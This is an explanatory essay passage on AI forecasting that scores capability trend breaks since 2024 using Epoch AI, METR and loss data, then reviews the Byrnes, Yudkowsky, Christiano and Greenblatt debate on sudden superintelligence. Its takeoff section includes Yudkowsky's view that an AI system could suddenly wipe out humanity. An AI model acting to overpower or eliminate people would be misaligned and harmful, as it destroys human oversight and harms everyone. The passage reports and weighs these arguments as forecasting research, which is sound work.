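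AI 2027 is the better test because this kind of selection affects it much less. It became famous within weeks, before anyone could know how accurate it would be, and its authors have published assessments both when it was behind and when it was ahead. Its reputation did owe something to the earlier scenario's success. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* opened by saying that Kokotajlo had got everything right in 2021, then listed his errors. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, had helped write the new scenario. Most of AI 2027's extraordinary predictions are for 2027 and later, so the part readers have argued about most has not been scored yet.

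## Breaks in the AI trend lines since 2024

The trend lines of AI progress have broken several times since 2024, and each break is a small test of the no-vaporware rule. The result depends on how much earlier progress the break equaled, whether it changed the level of capability or the rate of progress, and whether known methods can explain it. A large jump from an unknown method would be evidence that the rule makes writers miss sudden jumps, while faster progress from familiar methods would suggest only that writers had underestimated those methods.

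The broadest of these lines is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from dozens of benchmarks. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would mislead. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. In its basic form:

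chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here a measures how sharply a test separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty is right half the time, and a model two units more able is right 88% of the time. Epoch AI then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no natural zero, so "10% more capable" has no meaning, but the rise in scores can be compared between years.

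### A jump and a steeper slope in 2024

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

The level jumped too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had set the record of 130.0 twelve weeks earlier, and o1-mini scored 136.6. AI Impacts' formula for discontinuities gives:

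(136.6 − 130.0) ÷ 6 − 0.23 = 0.87 years

The jump was therefore worth about ten months of progress, or three to thirteen months given Epoch AI's margin of error for o1-mini. The old rate of 6 points a year includes several models that came out after o1-mini. Someone measuring in September 2024 would have seen the record rise by only 3 points a year since GPT-4 and estimated the jump at about two years of progress.

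The faster growth soon mattered more than the original jump. At the old rate of 6 points a year, the record would have reached about 142 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. That 21-point gap equals nearly three and a half years of progress at that rate. The jump accounts for about 5 of the points and the faster growth for the other 16.

A bend in a line can also come from smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves to see which one describes progress best:

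| Curve | Formula (t is time in years) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Progress at a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a change of slope, or both |
| Broken line | A straight line that may bend once | A change of slope at one date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gentle acceleration |
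| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Growth that compounds |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Infinite ability at a definite date |

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the data and measured its error in predicting the following six months. It repeated the test, adding one data point each time, until the data ran out. Ge and colleagues instead compared time-horizon curves on the same data used to fit them. Epoch AI's test is fairer because a flexible curve gets no credit for fitting old results.

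Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. Dividing the models this way also benefits somewhat from hindsight, since nobody would have thought of it before reasoning models existed.

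A single straight line gave the best predictions for the fourth measure, an index based on a test called WeirdML V2. Models taking this test have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI could also have missed a real break, because it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can automatically check answers and reward the model for correct ones. Progress in work that is harder to check may have sped up less.

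Familiar methods produced o1, as Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had anticipated, but nobody could look up in advance how much the combination would add.

### Time horizons that double twice as fast

METR has revised its estimate that time horizons double every seven months, after adding longer tasks to its test and removing some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* gives new figures in which the horizon has been growing about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. In two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about nine hours at the old rate and 100 hours at the new one.

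Forecasters had trouble adjusting to the change. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly under 20, and she added a few hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. But METR's 95% interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because its test contained few tasks that long. The seven-month trend implied about 6.4 hours, within that interval, so this one model could not prove a break.

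The growth rate is more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human working times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by at most 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction because people work at different speeds. The analysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong as well.

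The same proportional increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and thirty minutes long are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to thirty with a small gain in ability, but needs a much larger gain to go from thirty minutes to five hours. The leading models mostly crossed the two-to-thirty-minute range before the end of 2024. If this finding is right, ability has since accelerated more than the growth in horizons suggests.

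Todd, an independent writer on AI, estimated in the spring that the next Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, would have a horizon of about 40 hours, though the longest task in the test took 30 hours. By November, METR's researchers were describing the problem more generally in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which says these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

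### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

Scores on a single benchmark can move much faster than an index. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning by having players work out what to do in unfamiliar environments. People could solve every environment, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

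Nobody can convert this rise into years of earlier progress, because the test is new and has no earlier trend. A score near zero also hides improvement, as it did in the dispute over emergent abilities. Models may have been getting better at exploring and planning long before they could finish an environment. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in another run with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so about 30 points of that result depended on the setup.

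The low ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026 were poor evidence that AI needed a new principle to pass the test. GPT-3's developers had wrongly drawn a similar conclusion from its failure on word meanings. But the fast rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores doesn't show that AI became generally more capable at the same speed, and the test would be only one of many in ECI.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, only two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic tracks its models with AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. The scale is different, so points on the two can't be compared directly. In the system card for a later model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the eight models that had led its range up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it:

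5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

On hacking tasks, its lead over the trend was about seven months. Other estimates from the data are similar. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts six months of progress in two months, a lead of four months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts progress as high as 8.6 months in two, a lead of more than six months. All of these leads are smaller than the ten-month jump from reasoning models.

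Opus 4.7, released later the same month, was only one point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead of it. If a better method had suddenly improved all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should have jumped too. Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger class of models, and its price was about five times higher, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times bigger. This suggests that concentrated spending caused a jump in level. If computing power and better methods together normally bring sixfold progress a year, as in the earlier example, a training run about twice as large as expected would produce a five-month lead.

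Later evidence makes this explanation less certain. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, and that outsiders usually overestimate the number. He adds that better methods have contributed more than computing power to recent progress. Mythos Preview could still be an exception, because he gives the 10²⁶ limit for most of the models, not all.

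Whether there was a jump depends on whether the trend line covers Anthropic or the whole industry. Outside analysts converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's scale and got about 161, which was on trend for the industry. Todd first treated this as a conflict between two indexes, but a commenter pointed out that the estimate came from Anthropic's own AECI data. The model can be both a jump for Anthropic and on trend for the industry because Anthropic had been behind. On Epoch AI's index, Opus 4.6 scored about a point less than a model OpenAI released on the same day. By 23 April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 161.7. A scenario about the best AI in the world would therefore have missed very little in April 2026, even though one about Anthropic alone would have missed a jump.

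### Anthropic's faster year

A single model can't show that the slope has changed, but a year of models can. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind the rough doubling. Since October 2025, AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. How far this has put Anthropic ahead of its old line depends on how METR does the analysis:

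| Analysis | Speed compared with the old rate | Lead over the old line after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 11 months |
| Lowest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 times | 1 month |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 times | 23 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 5 months |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration comes from the low starting point. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison.

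The data on public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old pace. Mowshowitz argues that METR's data on unreleased models rule this out, because those models continue to pull away from the old trend line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the published points with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper slope afterwards, and found that the new slope was 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one. METR's figure of 1.9, which comes from fitting a single steeper line, may therefore include some of the jump. If so, Anthropic's lead over its old trend will grow more slowly from now on than that figure implies.

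METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably had more influence in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Readers can't check the central judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of progress in methods.

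The steeper slope began around October 2025, but METR did not publish its estimate until November 2026, so outsiders had less warning than a trend line is supposed to give. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. A more serious threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has crossed this threshold too, although Anthropic had said only that it might do so soon.

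### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest break, counted in years, is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If a model gave three correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 20%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.84, which corresponds to a typical probability of 43%.

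In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code, as part of a proposal for safety limits based on loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 43%, one year at the old rate would raise that to 44%, and one year at the new rate would raise it to 50%.

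From February to November, the new rate adds up to a fall of about 0.117:

0.117 ÷ 0.022 = 5.3 years of progress at the old rate

Only nine months had passed, so OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its old line. Several models contributed to this lead, so it is a change of slope rather than a single jump. The old line was nearly flat, so even a modest improvement would have put OpenAI years ahead of it. The Eiffel Tower was ten thousand years ahead of the trend in building heights for the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier.

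The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen code to test on, and its models since GPT-4o split text into tokens differently from earlier ones, which can affect the loss. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact could explain the break but doubts that it does.

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. It falls over time, as OpenAI's does, but each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that people can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. The charts therefore can't show which company's models predict text better, and a fall of 0.1 may be a larger improvement at one company than at the other.

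Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their ECI capability scores as 127 and 149. At ECI's pre-2024 rate, a 22-point gain would have taken nearly four years, but OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart. Someone who followed only loss would have missed the 2024 break.

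In 2026 the opposite happened. Loss started to fall quickly, while the ECI record rose by about 15 points a year between December 2025 and June 2026, close to its rate since 2024. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, published on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, and METR hypothesizes that this is why loss broke from its trend while ECI and METR's own index did not. This would fit the idea that a smooth trend is made of S-curves. Longer reasoning would have raised the index while pretraining stood still, and better pretraining would have taken over as the gains from reasoning slowed.

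### Has AI sped up its own development?

The most consequential explanation of the 2026 breaks is that AI now does enough research to speed up its own development. Anthropic's staff use AI heavily. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code output per engineer was eight times its earlier level in the second quarter of 2026, but cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. In a survey, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

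Progress speeds up less than researchers' productivity does, because experiments still need chips. Todd estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR's estimates imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since AI accounts for 80% of the increase from the old rate to 1.9 times that rate. If Todd's relationship holds at higher levels, that would require researchers to be about four times as productive. This would mean that by autumn, AI was helping Anthropic's researchers about as much as they had said in spring, when outside experts didn't believe them.

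This explanation doesn't fit the earlier breaks well. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have produced reasoning models, and Todd argues that the models available before Mythos Preview couldn't have helped enough to cause its jump. METR found that AI still can't make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

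### Reinforcement learning at two different dates

Another explanation does not require AI to have contributed to the speedup. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, commenting on METR's assessment, argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both accelerations if Anthropic adopted it later.

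Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. If AI-assisted research had sped up the whole industry, OpenAI should have accelerated again when Anthropic did:

| Company | First and last model | ECI points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 11.7 | 17 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 16.9 | 13 |
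| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 15.6 | 22 |

OpenAI's pace barely changed, and it falls to 12 points a year if the second period ends with the standard version of GPT-5.5 instead of the more expensive Pro version. Anthropic's pace rose by about two-thirds. These results support nostalgebraist's view, although individual scores have a margin of error of about three points and the data end before the models of autumn 2026.

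This explanation is weakest on timing, because Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. The explanation works only if the important change was a large increase in the scale of this training, and outsiders can't see when that happened. METR could see Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current speed to AI.

If nostalgebraist is right, the faster growth should not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. A company can raise that share from 1% to 50% only once, and afterwards reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget. If AI is instead causing the acceleration, growth should continue at the same pace or speed up further.

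### Two years of delayed fixes

Reinforcement learning can't explain the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, because that loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation, that the kink in the graph marks the end of a delay. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply those improvements along with computing power it hadn't been able to use. Its president described a new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together.

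The numbers roughly fit gw's explanation. Loss fell by 0.044 during the two years of delay, at 0.022 a year, and by another 0.117 over the next nine months. Over the whole period, that averages about 0.06 a year, or 2.7 times the old rate rather than seven times. The old rate was also unusually low because the delay had flattened the trend line. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI runs out of stored improvements. There was no sign of a slowdown in November, when an unreleased OpenAI model had a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, although a few months may be too soon to tell.

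Improvements of this kind may be ordinary. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training settings reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Nobody has shown that the same split holds in the largest models, but a scenario writer could project steady improvements in data without assuming any new technology.

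The three explanations can all be partly true because they cover different breaks. Reinforcement learning fits the 2024 break best, delayed fixes fit OpenAI's loss, and the evidence for AI-assisted research is strongest in Anthropic's most recent months. None depends on a principle that was unknown when the break began. The scaling form of the rule allows for more reinforcement learning and bigger pretraining runs, and the feedback form allows for AI speeding up research.

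Trend extrapolation did no better at the first break, even though it allows for any number of future inventions. Extending the ECI line in early 2024 would have underestimated mid-2026 capabilities by more than three years of progress. A scenario writer limited to existing technology could have come closer by asking what would happen if companies trained models to reason at length.

However, outsiders know the causes only in outline because companies keep their best methods secret. A laboratory could be using a new principle without outsiders knowing. dprkay noticed that one Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report had a favourite explanation for the company's acceleration, but Anthropic had redacted it. The public version describes it only as a "non-AI factor".

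## The argument that the decisive method has not been invented yet

Familiar methods can plausibly explain every break in the AI trend lines since 2024, but some researchers expect the most important break to come from a method nobody has found yet. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work and how to make it safe, argued this in his two-part 2025 essay *Foom & Doom* ("foom" is slang for an extremely fast rise in ability). He thinks large language models will never become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at practically all thinking. He expects a different paradigm, or basic way of building AI, to reach superintelligence suddenly. If he is right, a writer who follows the no-vaporware rule can describe the years before superintelligence but not its arrival.

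### Byrnes's four premises

Byrnes argues that at least one powerful learning method is still undiscovered, because nobody knows how the human cortex works. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, and he regards it as one general learning method that begins with almost no knowledge. The brain's design has to fit into about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet that design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets.

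His second premise is that language models won't reach superintelligence first, however much companies enlarge or retrain them. People can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other kind of mind. Byrnes expects that language models will never do this alone, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay.

Third, he thinks the new method will need very little computing power, about a thousandth of what the largest language models of 2022 used. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so a human-level system would take about 2 × 10²². Ten H100s, a common AI chip, could do that in about two months if each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Tens of thousands of groups could afford it. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. Storing them at one byte each would take 100 terabytes of memory, or some 3,000 gaming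 cards with 32 gigabytes apiece. That estimate assumes a computer needs one stored number for every connection, and nobody knows whether that's true.

The last premise is that the path from unimpressive to superhuman will be short. Byrnes guesses between zero and 30 person-years of research, whereas he estimates that AI 2027 implies millions. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, so by the time it could do anything that language models can't, it would have done most of the hard part. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it well beyond that took little extra work. Byrnes expects the whole change to take two years at most, and thinks a single training run might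 complete it within a week.

Someone who gives each premise an even chance and treats them as independent gets a probability of about 6%. But the premises support one another, since a simple method is more likely to be both cheap and quick to perfect. That person's probability should therefore be higher than 6%, which is already high for an event of this size.

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier, but he gives counterexamples such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, remained unsolved despite a $1 million prize. A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026. The analogy still shows that an idea can stay hidden for a long time while many clever people look for it, but AI's role in the proof is awkward for his second premise.

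### Why Yudkowsky expects no clear warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued in 2017 that people shouldn't wait for an obvious sign that human-level AI is close. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes an experiment in which smoke filled a room where groups of three students were answering a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to react, and Yudkowsky thinks AI has no equivalent. He also argues that experts judge how far away an achievement is by how hard it would be with their current tools, although the people who finally succeed will have better ones. This objection applies directly to the no-vaporware rule, at least when someone uses the rule to estimate dates.

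Four years later, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated in writing whether AI would advance suddenly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so people would see enormous effects from AI before the most extreme ones. Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth to continue until an AI system suddenly wiped out humanity.

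Yudkowsky's main point was that a system with 95% of the right technology may have almost none of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of the human brain, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. No cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. Over 10,000 generations, the neutron population in a nuclear reactor shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, and grows about 22,000-fold if each leads to 1.001.

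The reactor example is weaker evidence for a sudden jump than it seems. If each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times as large as the last, the population takes 693 generations to double. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, but if one round of AI improvement takes two weeks, 693 rounds take about 27 years. Crossing the threshold produces a sudden jump only if rounds are very short or each brings a large gain.

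Yudkowsky also thinks important inventions often come from a neglected part of a busy field. Many people were spending money on ways to travel in 1903, but few were building anything like the Wrights' aeroplane. Companies were spending billions on software in 2016, but no other medium-sized team with comparable computers was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He accepts that advanced AI might come from the most crowded part of the field, but he wants a reason to expect that.

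### Christiano's case for a worse version first

Christiano argues that when many people are competing to improve the same thing, they have already found the easy gains, so a new idea rarely puts anyone far ahead. An individual project may suddenly start working when someone fixes a bad setting, but the best system in the field has no such obvious faults. He attributed AlphaGo's lead to a large laboratory entering a field where individual programmers had set the records, and thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress.

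The profit motive strengthens the argument. If it is worth investing a certain amount to train an AI system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth investing half as much to train one that could only transform the economy. Somebody should therefore have built the weaker system already. Christiano explains the gap between chimpanzees and humans by saying that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, and that qualities nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. AI Impacts found that jumps are more common in features than in measures of performance, which fits his explanation, though its samples are small.

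He expects fast progress. Once AI doubles the speed of AI research, he thinks the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. He claims that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as productive as they are, so people will see AI that is mediocre at research before AI that is superb at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap between the two might be a month, or even an hour.

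Competition removes easy improvements only from the methods people are competing to improve. A method that performs poorly on every commercial task attracts little money, so it may have large, easy improvements left when someone finally makes it work, however much language-model companies compete with each other.

### What has happened since 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding things to bet on because Yudkowsky's most confident predictions were about the final stage. In a follow-up, they agreed to bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

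| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Christiano: coding assistants will start below $10 million a year in income, then double annually | That gives at most $160 million in 2025. Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of over $500 million by September |
| Christiano: AI will greatly speed up coding before anything catastrophic happens | It has |
| Christiano: Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will lose its large markup | Nvidia became the world's most valuable company |
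| Olympiad gold by 2025: under 8% (Christiano), over 16% (Yudkowsky) | AI reached that level in July 2025 |
| Christiano: world output will double in four years before it doubles in one | Neither has happened |

The Olympiad result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence from one question. Income grew faster than Christiano expected, but the figures don't show whether it grew in jumps. Nvidia's success has little bearing on the dispute, since a chipmaker can keep its prices high whether or not AI progresses smoothly.

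The order of events is more informative, and so far it has matched the sequence Christiano described. METR's estimate implies that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic about 1.7-fold by autumn 2026, close to the doubling that Christiano treated as an important intermediate stage. When Christiano described AI gradually taking over AI research, Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of it sounded like something from after the end of the world. Epoch AI found that even the arrival of reasoning models mostly changed the rate of progress rather than causing a sudden jump.

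This evidence covers only the crowded part of the field that Christiano was describing. It can't rule out an unknown method from elsewhere, although such a method would now have more competition. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes heavy investment in alternatives to language models. It quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever saying the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". More money makes it more likely that a new paradigm will arrive soon, but also that people will notice its arrival.

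### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

In reply to Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research granted that a new paradigm might come but disputed how it would arrive. He argued that early versions would be inefficient and that researchers could combine them with language models, so the new method would partly blend into existing trends, perhaps making them steeper. He also expects it to work first on huge computers. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, he expects someone to have used a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research.

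A simple core idea doesn't guarantee quick progress either. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain most of what makes modern language models work, yet people took years to develop them. Another reader added that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's method probably has many parts that were each useful alone. Engineers might need years to find them all. But even if evolution built the method gradually, engineers who copy it part by part may see nothing work until the last part is in place.

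Greenblatt also quantified the climb through the human range. AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned only by playing itself, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. From this he estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a climb of 5.5 standard deviations (a measure of how far apart people's abilities are), takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. He expects AI in general to improve more slowly near the top of the human range, by about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same climb would take about 38,000 times as much.

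Whether such a climb is slow depends on where it starts. If computing power and better methods together bring sixfold progress a year, the possibilities are:

| Extra computing power needed | If human-level AI first needs 2 × 10²² calculations | If it first needs the largest run anyone can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 6 × 10²³, easily available | 1.9 years |
| 300 times | 6 × 10²⁴, easily available | 3.2 years |
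| 38,000 times | 8 × 10²⁶, within reach of the largest data centres | 5.9 years |

If Byrnes is right about the starting point, existing data centres remove most of the delay that Greenblatt expects. They therefore disagree mainly about whether researchers will make the method efficient before or after it does anything impressive. Byrnes says the efficiency work will come first, because nobody would run a training program for a year if a few months of work could make the method much faster. Greenblatt says the impressive results will come first, because a company that saw a promising result would immediately try the method on a bigger computer.

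### What the history of language models suggests

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes responds to Greenblatt that if researchers usually need thousands of person-years to make a new method efficient, the history of language models should show it. He estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the transformer (the network design behind today's models), have cut the computing power needed for training by less than a factor of ten. He attributes much of the other progress to better data, adjustments for particular hardware, and ways of handling longer texts. If he is right, researchers quickly got close to the best their method could do.

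He tests this on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. He roughly attributes a factor of six to cheaper hardware, five to better learning methods, 2.5 to adjustments to the hardware and eight to better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account could fit, so they don't confirm it.

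Byrnes relies on experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations multiplied that gain by less than ten. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gap to innovations whose advantage grows with computing power.

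That finding supports both sides. A method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable in a small laboratory, so outsiders may get little warning. But its advantage then appears on large computers, as Greenblatt expects, and not on a gaming card. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes that such algorithms could support arguments for or against a software-driven explosion in AI progress.

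A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objected that Byrnes leaves too much out of his count. Reinforcement learning lets a small model match a larger one trained without it, and it enabled models to do advanced mathematics and programming that had been far beyond them. The objection is a good one. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, one of the paradigm's most valuable parts, didn't arrive until 2024, seven years after researchers introduced the transformer. A brain-like paradigm could have similar delays. Byrnes had already argued that such a paradigm would need neither huge collections of text nor much computing power, so researchers could try ideas much faster.

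### Do recent results remove the need for a new paradigm?

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that imitating human text naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge. Existing methods have since exceeded that limit in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were not in any text that a model could have imitated. This weakens his second premise, at least for fields in which a computer can check the answer.

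Byrnes gave his most detailed defence of this view in March 2026, before those proofs, in a post and discussion titled *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He objects that a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, stay fixed while it works. When a person studies a new subject for weeks, their brain changes, and they later read the same page with more understanding. A model can write notes, but Byrnes says it must interpret them afresh for each token it produces, using a limited number of layers.

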